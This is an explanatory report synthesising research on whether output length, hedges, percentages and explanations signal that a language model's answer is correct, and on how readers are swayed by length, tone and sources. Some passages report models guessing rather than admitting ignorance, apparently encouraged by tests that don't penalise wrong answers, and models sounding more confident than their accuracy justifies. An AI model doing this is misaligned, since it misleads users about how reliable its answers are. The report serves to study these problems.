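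A length rule learned on one test can fail on another for the same reason. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B averaged about 5,300 tokens on MATH-500 and 16,100 on AIME. A rule that rejected everything over 10,000 tokens might work on MATH-500, but it would reject an AIME attempt of average length, even though the model got 72% of its AIME attempts right. The test with longer answers can even be the one with higher accuracy. The same model wrote about twice as much on AMC, a competition easier than AIME, as on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, and was right more often (90% against 83%). The rule would also have to change with the model, because Gemma-3-27B averaged only about 770 tokens on MATH-500.

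Other features of an output may be informative only because they track its length. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's attempts at MATH-500. Longer outputs have more room for such words, and after a correction for length, the count's AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

### When failed attempts run longer

The same pattern appears outside mathematics. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 5,111 questions about the structure of molecules, such as how many rings one has. For each of the ten best models, wrong answers were longer on average than correct ones. But letting models reason for longer generally improved their results. GPT-OSS 120B, an openly available model from OpenAI, scored 26.5% at its medium reasoning setting and 47.5% at its high one. Choosing the medium setting because wrong answers tend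 to be longer would have lowered its score by 21 points.

More reasoning seemed to hurt accuracy on a hard test of social reasoning. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models what people believe about other people's beliefs, up to four levels deep. Errors by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 clustered among responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, though less strongly on easier tests. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers cut off its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

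A limit on output length may have skewed these results. The researchers capped outputs at 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is about 8,000 characters at roughly four characters per token. DeepSeek-R1's errors cluster near that length, so some of these failures may be attempts cut off before reaching an answer. The limit could also explain part of the gain from making Qwen3-8B answer early. The best cutoff also varied, with Qwen3-32B doing best at 2,000 tokens on the hard test and 1,000 on an easier one.

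Neither study compares right and wrong attempts at the same question, so difficulty could account for much of the link. *ShorterBetter* (2025) controls for difficulty. Two small reasoning models each attempted 150 mathematics problems ten times, and the researchers kept the problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Wrong attempts were longer than right attempts at the same problem, on average by about 5,500 tokens for one model and 5,900 for the other. A model that has made a mistake may generate many tokens trying to recover.

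*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compares people and models on the same items in three kinds of task. On visual puzzles, models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones at the same puzzle, while people's failed attempts were shorter. Some people failed quickly after making few changes to the puzzle grid, which fits the idea that they gave up. Anyone who judges a model's effort by human standards could therefore mistake longer work on these puzzles for a sign that the model succeeded.

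On a test of intuitive reasoning, the models' failed attempts were also about 39% longer than successful ones on the same question. On a third task, about logical relations, successful attempts were instead about 36% longer in the comparison among models alone, but that figure is shaky because each model made only five to eight errors. Each model answered each question only once, so Wang compares different models on the same question, whereas *ShorterBetter* compares repeated attempts by one model.

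Longer reasoning may score better on a task that rewards thoroughness. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), models had to extract causes and effects from a text, and the score penalised both missed and invented links. Most did slightly better when they reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 0.50 on the quarter of cases with its shortest reasoning and 0.58 on the quarter with its longest. The correlation between length and score was statistically significant for only two models, and weak in both.

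### What happens when people demand brevity

Even if wrong answers are often long, asking for a shorter one doesn't make the question easier, and the effect on accuracy depends on what the model leaves out. It can drop padding without harming accuracy, but dropping a caveat, such as "at sea level" from a claim about the boiling point of water, can make a true claim false. Leaving out a step of working can cause a mistake that the model would otherwise have avoided.

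The largest reported benefit of brevity comes from *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026), which measured it on 115 problems picked from 1,485 because large models did worse on them than small ones. Limits such as 50 words for a mathematics problem raised the large models' accuracy on these by 26 percentage points, from about 40%, and lowered the small models' accuracy by 3. Because the problems were selected for the large models' failures with the usual prompt, almost any change of prompt had more room to help those models than to hurt them. The experiment therefore can't show what brevity would do on the other 1,370.

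Even among the chosen problems, brevity didn't always help. On BoolQ, where a model answers questions about a passage, the large models fell slightly further behind the small ones. Hakim suggests the large models needed the extra words to connect information from different sentences. When Hakim asked for only the final answer, accuracy fell for both sizes of model.

Asking a model to be brief may also have little effect on its reasoning. In *SEER* (2025), an instruction to reason concisely usually shortened the reasoning only a little, and in several cases accuracy stayed the same or improved. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, which has a built-in control for reasoning length and cut its reasoning by more than half on a programming test.

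Shortening the visible answer often removes useful detail. *BenchOverflow* (2026) tests a reminder to be concise on prompts that tend to produce very long outputs, and finds that it lowered the share of fully correct responses. In several models, this was mostly because otherwise complete answers became partial, rather than because the models stopped answering the question.

Brevity can do more harm when the question contains a false assumption. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions that included some based on satirical articles and other unreliable sources. One question was about which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won an election. A sample wrong answer named Italy and described a secret agreement between the French and Italian leaders. Instructions such as "Answer the question briefly"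 made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%.

Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that models told to be brief leave out the nuance or justification needed to reject a false claim. A correction can still be short. If someone asks when Sydney became the capital of Australia, "It never did" is short and correct. But a model told to answer in a few words may give a year instead, because the user asked for one.

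## What confidence tells you about correctness

A chatbot asked for Australia's capital can answer "Canberra" flatly, add a hedge such as "I think", attach a percentage, or say that it doesn't know. Readers normally see only these forms of expressed confidence, not the two usual measures of internal confidence, which are the model's token probabilities and the agreement between its repeated answers.

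A hedge is likely to be good evidence of how reliable an answer is if the wording matches the model's internal confidence and that confidence matches how often the model is right. Either condition can fail. A model that names Sydney nine times out of ten when asked for Australia's capital, and writes "definitely Sydney", expresses its internal confidence accurately but is wrong.

### Words and percentages compared with internal measures

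In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared hedges and percentages with both internal measures on the same questions. To turn hedges into numbers, they first had an AI model write answers with varying degrees of certainty in English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. Seven to ten native speakers of each language read 80 of these answers and gave the lowest and highest chance of being right that each answer seemed to express. Software then gave each new hedge from a tested model the values of the most similar rated hedges.

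The ratings show how vague hedges are. In English, the average range ran from 39% to 61%. For about one expression in nine, including "I guess d", the raters' ranges fell into groups that didn't overlap. Italian and Hindi speakers read weak hedges as more confident than most other speakers did, and Japanese speakers read strong assurances as less confident. A hedge translated word for word may therefore convey a different probability.

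Terranova and colleagues then tested 23 versions of openly available models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. They compared four measures of each model's confidence: its token probabilities, the agreement among its ten attempts, its hedging, and the percentage it gave when asked for one.

Token probabilities were the best calibrated overall, followed by agreement, hedges and percentages. In some models, hedges were about as well calibrated as agreement. The models tended to state percentages in multiples of five. Hedges and percentages sometimes implied a confidence below 25%, even though a model that has picked the most likely of four options should be at least 25% confident in it.

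The scoring method may have made hedges look slightly worse than they are. Terranova and colleagues treat a hedge as a spread of probabilities rather than a single number. If readers take a hedge to mean anything from 40% to 80%, it gets some calibration error even when exactly 60% of the answers containing it are right. Percentages don't get this added error, so the finding that hedges beat percentages is more secure than the finding that agreement beats hedges.

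Asking the model to describe its confidence also made its token probabilities less well calibrated. Their calibration error averaged 0.11 when the model had to give only a letter, and 0.28 when it also had to describe its confidence after seeing five examples. The examples may have contributed to this. One of them correctly answers an easy question about allergy treatment "with very little confidence", which could teach a model that stated confidence is unrelated to a question's difficulty.

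The usual training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot generally improved the discrimination of the internal measures but worsened their calibration. It also improved the calibration of hedges and percentages. Larger models were better calibrated, and none of the 23 tested had more than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the errors may be smaller in today's largest models.

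### Why the order changes on open questions

Token probabilities work better as a measure of confidence on multiple-choice questions than on free-form answers. When the whole answer is one letter, the probability of that letter is the probability the model assigns to its choice. In an ordinary sentence, the same answer can begin with "Canberra", "The capital" or "It's", and the model divides its probability among these wordings. The average probability of the words then depends partly on how predictable the phrasing is, so a fluent but false sentence can have a high average.

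Terranova and colleagues checked this by giving five mid-sized models 500 of the questions in each language without the answer options. Another AI model graded the replies.

| Open questions | Calibration error | AUC | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.537 | 0.554 | 27.7% |
| Hedge | 0.490 | 0.564 | 25.1% |

Hedges now had the lower calibration error, but both errors were very large. An error of 0.537 is what a model would have if it were 81% confident on average and right 28% of the time. Neither measure was much better than guessing at identifying wrong answers.

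These figures may be too pessimistic for ordinary use. A question such as "Which of the following is true for all bases?" has no clear answer without the options, and a test made from multiple-choice questions may contain many like it. Still, a low calibration error on a multiple-choice test is little reason to trust the same model's confidence in a written answer.

### What a model's "I think" stands for

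A model might use hedges consistently, but differently from people. If it used "perhaps" only for answers it repeats 90% of the time, a reader who knew this could treat the word as a sign of high confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions.

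They start with the model's internal confidence in a single sentence. The model answers the same question several more times, and a model judge counts how many of the new answers contradict the sentence:

confidence in a sentence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ all new answers)

The *marker internal confidence* of "I think" is the model's average confidence in all the sentences where it uses "I think" on one set of questions. Suppose a model writes "I think the capital is Canberra" and two of ten new answers contradict it, so its confidence in that sentence is 0.8. If "I think" appears in two other sentences, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, its marker internal confidence is (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.4) ÷ 3, or 0.7.

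Like other measures of agreement, this one gives a high score to a model that repeats a common mistake. It also counts a new answer as support for the sentence if that answer only says "I'm not sure", because that doesn't contradict "Canberra".

Different hedges had similar values. Liu and Cohan measured the spread as the standard deviation of a model's marker values divided by their average. It ranged from 0.08 for two Gemini models to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B, with a median of 0.20. If the median model's markers average 0.8, a typical marker is only about 0.16 from that average. The models' confidence in individual sentences generally covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so the hedges could have reflected much more variation.

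The confidence values for markers such as "likely" and "perhaps" also shifted between sets of questions. On new questions from the same set, a marker's value differed from the model's confidence in a sentence by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. On a different set, the average error was 0.12 to 0.29, and GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26. These errors are about as large as the differences between markers, so someone who learned what "likely" and "perhaps" mean in a model's history answers might not be able to tell them apart in its science answers.

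Part of the shift comes from how hard the questions are. In seven of the 13 models, the correlation between a marker's value and the model's accuracy on a set of questions was above 0.6. "I think" tended to go with more consistent answers on the sets where the model did well.

The order of the markers seemed much more stable, but much of that agreement came from sentences with no hedge, which Liu and Cohan had counted as another marker. With those sentences included, most models had a rank correlation of 0.68 or more. A correlation of 1 means that a model's markers fall in the same order on two sets of questions, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

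| Model | Rank correlation with unhedged sentences | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

For most of these models, whether an answer contains a hedge is a more dependable signal than which hedge it uses, so a reader shouldn't make much of the difference between "likely" and "I believe". Qwen3-1.7B is an exception, and its small size suggests that a stable order of hedges doesn't require a very capable model.

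Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt that tells a model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. Earlier research had found that such prompts bring a model's wording closer to what people would take it to mean. In all four models tested, the markers' values moved closer together, and in Llama 3.1 8B the spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13. A prompt that makes hedges sound more appropriate may also make them less distinct.

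### Answering when the model doesn't know

"I don't know" is the strongest hedge. If a model reliably said it whenever it couldn't answer a question, even a bare "Canberra" would be good evidence that the answer was correct.

The research firm Artificial Analysis tests this with difficult factual questions. The first version of its test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law and health. At its launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and blamed tests that don't penalise wrong answers for encouraging models to guess. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, drops questions that had become too easy. The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which is really a guessing rate:

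guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate describes what a model does when it fails to give the correct answer, not how often it is wrong overall. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

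Two invented models, each with 100 questions, show how misleading it would be to read these as error rates.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 12% | 13% |
| Model E | 30 | 7 | 63 | 10% | 7% | 19% |

Model D guesses six times as often as Model E when it lacks the answer. But Model D's answers are still more likely to be correct, because it has the answer to far more questions. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero and be useless. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest guessing rates on the actual test, at 8%.

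Claude Fable 5.2 seems to be a real case like Model D. It has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale suggests, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrong. It failed to get 21% right, so its guessing rate is about 57% (12 of the 21). Yet about 87% of the answers it gave were correct.

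The guessing rate is still useful because it shows how much a reader can infer from a model answering at all. A model answers every question it gets right and, leaving partial answers aside, answers the rest at the guessing rate. The likelihood ratio for an answer rather than a refusal is therefore 1 divided by the guessing rate.

| Model | Guessing rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 1.7 |
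| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 25 |

For Model D, the odds of being right on any question are 80 to 20, or 4. An answer multiplies those odds by 1 ÷ 0.6, which gives 6.7, or an 87% chance of being right. The table shows that willingness to answer is weak evidence of correctness from GPT-6.2 Astra and strong evidence from Gemini 4 Argon, at least on questions like those in the test. It doesn't rank the four models by how often their answers are right, because that also depends on the prior odds, as it did for the invented check earlier.

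These rates can change quickly. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a rate of 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate on the older version of the test had fallen from 92% to 51% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

"Hallucination rate" also refers to very different measures. OpenAI's launch post gave GPT-6 Astra a rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% within hours (Fortune, 2026). The gap between 2% and 51% is so wide that the two figures almost certainly describe different questions, different denominators or both, rather than being two estimates of how often the model guesses when it doesn't know.

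### Where expressed confidence does work

Gemini 4 Argon's refusals are the clearest case of a model expressing doubt where it should. Hedges also give some indication of whether an answer is correct. In most of Liu and Cohan's question sets, the markers on wrong answers tended to have lower internal confidence than those on right answers, though the two groups overlapped. Hedges that a model uses when its answers vary were therefore more common where it was wrong.

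Liu and Cohan's results also suggest that hedges mislead people most when the model's internal confidence is high. Markers with high internal confidence tended to show a larger gap between that confidence and how decisive the wording sounds to people. Liu and Cohan suggest that models may use these markers automatically, regardless of how uncertain they are, and that markers with low internal confidence are closer to real hedges.

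Tao and colleagues found that hedges are often better calibrated than percentages, and in some cases better than token probabilities. Terranova and colleagues cite this finding, and their own results support the comparison with percentages. Someone who asks a chatbot for a percentage because a number seems more rigorous may therefore be getting the less reliable signal. Percentages are easier to compare across answers, but the comparison doesn't help if the model picks 90% by habit.

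Models also have trouble putting a known probability into words, so better internal confidence alone wouldn't fix their hedges. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts about events such as floods and cancer. Each model had to pick one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually picked the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again, but sometimes picked a weaker phrase for a higher probability. They did even worse at describing how uncertain the forecast itself was.

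In the first version of the task, a model had to work out the probability from 100 sample values, so it might have made a mistake before choosing a phrase. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore repeated the task with the summary figures in the prompt. The models became less sensitive to the topic but remained miscalibrated, which suggests the problem was their choice of words. Six of the nine models were small, with four to eight billion parameters. The score also penalized models for phrases they never used, so some of the poor calibration could come from a narrow vocabulary rather than from ranking the phrases in the wrong order of probability.

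### Rewriting the hedge to fit the record

If models choose hedges badly, a separate program can choose for them. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built one and tested it on five openly available models. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers a question 20 times. The program groups the answers by meaning, keeps one from the largest group and estimates the model's confidence, for example from the share of answers in that group.
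2. The program corrects this estimate, using the model's record on questions with known answers.
3. It looks up the corrected figure in a list of hedges, each with the range of confidence it conveys, and retrieves the five closest.
4. A language model rewrites the answer with the help of these hedges.

The correction in the second step is called Platt scaling. It works on the logarithm of the odds:

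log-odds after correction = w × log-odds before correction + b

The program fits *w* and *b* to the model's record. If *w* is 1, the correction multiplies the odds by the same number every time. Suppose a model is right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Its odds should be 2.33 instead of 9, so the correction multiplies them by 0.26. The same correction lowers a confidence of 60% to 28%.

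When the program used agreement between the 20 answers as its estimate, the calibration error of the final wording fell by 45% to 59%, depending on the set of questions. When it started from how confident the original answer sounded, the error fell by 38% to 43%. A second measure, which gives the heaviest penalty to wrong answers that clearly sound confident, fell by up to 66%.

When Yeh and colleagues gave the rewriting model the corrected figure without the list of suggested hedges, its wording followed the figure less closely. This fits what Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found, since a model can have the right number and still choose the wrong words. Simply telling a model to hedge when uncertain did worse than the full method on every measure.

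It is less clear how well this would work for human readers, because three small language models judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded. The same models had rated the hedges in the program's list, so its word choices were partly fitted to its judges. This is less of a worry because Yeh and colleagues also compared the judges' ratings with human ratings of other answers.

As long as *w* is positive, Platt scaling keeps scores in the same order, so it can't change the AUC. It could turn the earlier Model A into Model B, which is better calibrated but no better at finding errors. Finding errors requires an estimate that differs between right and wrong answers. Agreement between 20 answers may provide one, but generating them takes about 20 times as much computation as a single answer.

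### When a hedge or a percentage deserves weight

A hedge is useful evidence when someone knows how often the model has been right with and without one on the same kind of question. Suppose an accountant checks 400 of a chatbot's answers about tax and finds that 120 of the 200 hedged answers were right, compared with 180 of the 200 unhedged ones. The chatbot's next hedged answer about tax then has roughly a 60% chance of being right, and its next unhedged answer roughly 90%.

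A short record can't support that conclusion. If the accountant had checked only 20 answers of each kind, with the same proportions right, the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78% for hedged answers and from 70% to 97% for unhedged ones. These ranges overlap. With 200 answers of each kind, they narrow to 53% to 67% for hedged answers and 85% to 93% for unhedged ones, and no longer overlap.

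Few people will check 200 answers for each hedge a chatbot uses. Liu and Cohan's results suggest they don't need to, because the choice between one hedge and another is often unstable. Counting "I think", "probably" and "it's likely" together gives a usable record much sooner and probably loses little information.

The record also has to match the case being judged. The accountant's figures might not hold for answers in another language or for medical questions, since a model's hedges mean different things in different subjects. The figures could also stop being accurate when the developer releases a new version or the user changes the reasoning effort.

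A percentage needs the same kind of record, though it can be useful without being well calibrated, as with Model C. If a model gives 90% for almost every answer, the reader can see that in the record and ignore the number.

Even without a track record to go by, a hedge is a reason to check an answer, because checking is much less trouble than acting on a mistake. Unhedged answers are worth checking too. GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to more than half of the test questions it didn't get right, instead of saying that it didn't know.

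## How readers are swayed by length, fluency and tone

A well-calibrated hedge helps only if the reader gives it the right weight. Psychologists studied how people respond to length, fluency and confidence long before chatbots existed, and several of their results apply to anyone reading an answer they can't check.

### Findings from before chatbots

In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments for a proposal, either all strong or all weak. Students with nothing at stake agreed more after reading nine arguments than after reading three, even when all the arguments were weak. Students who expected the proposal to affect them read more critically, and extra weak arguments made them agree less.

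A year later, Wendy Wood, Carl Kallgren and Rebecca Preisler found a similar divide based on how much people knew about the topic. Longer messages were more persuasive to people who knew little, while better-informed people responded to the quality of the arguments. Chatbot users may have a lot at stake, but they often ask about things they know little about.

Ease of reading can have a similar effect. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that either stood out from the background or blended into it. People were somewhat more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read, although its colour had no bearing on whether it was true.

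The confidence heuristic is the tendency to take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Paul Price and Eric Stone tested it in 2004 with two imaginary financial advisers, one of whom gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser knew more.

People's preference for confident advisers can reverse once they see the advisers' mistakes. In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, mock jurors at first found a confident witness more believable. After they learned that a detail was wrong, they found a witness who had been unsure of that detail more believable than one who had been certain.

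Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found in 2013 that confident advisers who were often wrong lost credibility when people knew their accuracy. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate, and people were less interested in buying the records of the more confident ones. Chatbot users are usually in this second situation, because checking an answer takes effort and a confident answer gives them less reason to check.

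### Judging an answer by its explanation

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can use a chatbot's explanations to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

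In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in each model's usual style. The researchers compared the readers' estimates with the model's internal confidence, taken from its token probabilities.

| Model | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one about three times in four, while readers did only slightly better than guessing. The models' usual explanations didn't convey much of the information their internal confidence contained about which answers were wrong.

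The readers' AUC may be slightly too low. The researchers' printed formula gives no credit for ties, so if their software followed it, repeating round numbers such as 90% would have lowered the readers' score. This would have little effect on an AUC calculated from token probabilities, which rarely tie.

Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, but the choice of questions may explain some of that. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would have expected a higher score. That expectation can't explain the low AUC, which depends only on how readers ranked the answers.

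In the second experiment, another 179 people saw answers in nine styles, which combined three levels of confidence ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Each question appeared about equally often in each style, so neither length nor tone was evidence of whether the answer was right.

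Readers thought an answer was more likely to be correct when the model said it was sure, and when the explanation was long rather than short or missing. The extra text didn't help them find errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no real difference.

These AUCs are low partly because the researchers attached phrases like "I am sure" to answers regardless of the model's confidence, so readers who relied on the phrases were misled. To see what would happen if tone were informative, the researchers kept only the estimates for answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Both calibration and AUC were then better than with the usual explanations. This was a reanalysis of existing estimates, not a new experiment, but it suggests that readers can use a hedge when it reflects the model's confidence.

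Spotting a doubtful answer didn't help people find a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and 82% of these matched the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the tone of the model's answers to its confidence didn't improve participants' answers either. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at judging the model's answers on it.

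Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may explain themselves so convincingly partly because developers train them on answers that raters prefer, and raters tend to like detailed ones. All three models are now old. Newer ones may hedge in more informative ways, so readers of their explanations could achieve an AUC above 0.59. The finding that length and tone influence people is less likely to be out of date, and later experiments have tested such features separately.

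### Changing only the tone

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how a single sentence about confidence affected whether people accepted a model's answer. They showed 68 people answers to six factual questions each, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each answer came with a few sentences of reasoning that ended with a statement of certainty, a statement of hesitation or neither. People accepted 96% of the answers when the reasoning ended with certainty, 91% when it ended with neither and 84% when it ended with hesitation.

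Half of the explanations contained a planted error. In the Miami example, the flawed version puts Miami in California but still correctly concludes that it isn't on the West Coast. People accepted 86% of the answers with flawed reasoning and 94% of those with sound reasoning. This 8-point difference was smaller than the 12-point difference between a certain and a hesitant sentence.

The answer about Miami was true and the planted error was in the reasoning, so accepting the answer wasn't a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that a sentence of assurance affects people's decisions, but it doesn't show how often such a sentence leads them to accept a false answer. Acceptance was also already at 91%, so a confident sentence could not raise it much. Showing the reasoning at once, after a delay or only when the reader clicked a button made no significant difference.

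A friendly, conversational manner can also make false information more believable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each submitted one prompt from a list and got incorrect information in reply, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

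Liao and Sundar also tested ways to encourage checking. Some participants saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a button to verify the information, some could choose whether to click, and some had no way to verify it. The icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given a choice clicked, but they may have been more sceptical to begin with, so clicking may not fully explain their lower trust.

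Every reply in this experiment was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether conversational style makes people worse at telling true from false. The style might increase belief in true information just as much. But a reader who believes more of everything will also believe more false claims, and false medical advice can do serious harm.

Politeness may have the opposite effect. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and report that participants were less likely to believe a chatbot's false information when the chatbot was polite. "Friendly" may therefore be too broad a category, and findings about chattiness may not apply to politeness.

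### Do longer explanations hide errors?

A longer explanation gives readers more opportunities to notice a mistake, but also more to read. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length with 24 working professionals and 15 critical-thinking problems, such as deciding whether a statement depends on a particular assumption. GPT-5 wrote an analysis and a conclusion for each problem, and participants judged whether the response was correct.

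Seven of the responses were wrong. In these, the researchers had changed the conclusion and left the reasoning alone, so a careful reader could find the error by comparing the two.

| Length of response | Wrong responses that readers caught | 95% interval | Right responses that readers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13% to 42% | 72% |
| Medium | 54% | 36% to 71% | 81% |
| Long | 31% | 17% to 49% | 80% |

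Readers caught fewer than half of the errors in short and long responses, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin. They mostly accepted what they read. The researchers had predicted that medium-length responses would work best, and one plausible reason is that they give enough reasoning to reveal the mismatch without tiring the reader.

The evidence for a best length is weak, however. Each problem had only one response, between 42 and 150 words long, and the researchers sorted the responses into three length groups afterwards. Only seven responses were wrong, an average of two or three per group. The result could be the same if the medium group happened to contain the most obvious mistakes. A stronger test would give different people short, medium and long versions of the same wrong response.

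### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Longer answers often contain an explanation, a list of sources or both, and the two have different effects. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. The participants looked for supporting detail, asked for sources and became suspicious when the chatbot contradicted itself. The researchers then tested these features on 308 people, who each answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time.

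| What came with Theta's answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answers tended to sound more plausible. The overall levels of agreement are therefore a poor guide to everyday questions, and the differences between rows are more useful.

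An explanation increased agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 5. It also made people more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Sources increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources restored most of the lost agreement with wrong answers.

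Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them and about 20% for those who had none. The people who opened sources may have been more careful in general, but the pattern suggests that reading sources helps more than seeing that they exist.

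Seeing sources can make people more confident. When Theta answered wrongly without an explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant sources might raise confidence as much without giving careful readers a way to find the error.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta placed more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

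The contradictions arose by chance in ChatGPT's text, so something else about those three questions could explain part of the difference. Still, each explanation contained the facts needed to reject the answer, and about seven in ten people agreed with the answer anyway. To reject the Brazil answer, readers only had to compare two numbers in the same paragraph.

### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

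Some chatbots also show their written reasoning, called a *reasoning trace*, or a summary of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether traces and summaries help people who can't solve a problem themselves. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

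The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the solution, and each of the others also saw either a full trace, a summary, an explanation of why the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
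| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The argument in favour of the answer made readers more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Readers who saw arguments on both sides accepted more right answers than the solution-only group, and fewer wrong answers than any other group in the study. An argument against a wrong answer may point to its flaw, and even a poor argument reminds the reader that the answer could be wrong.

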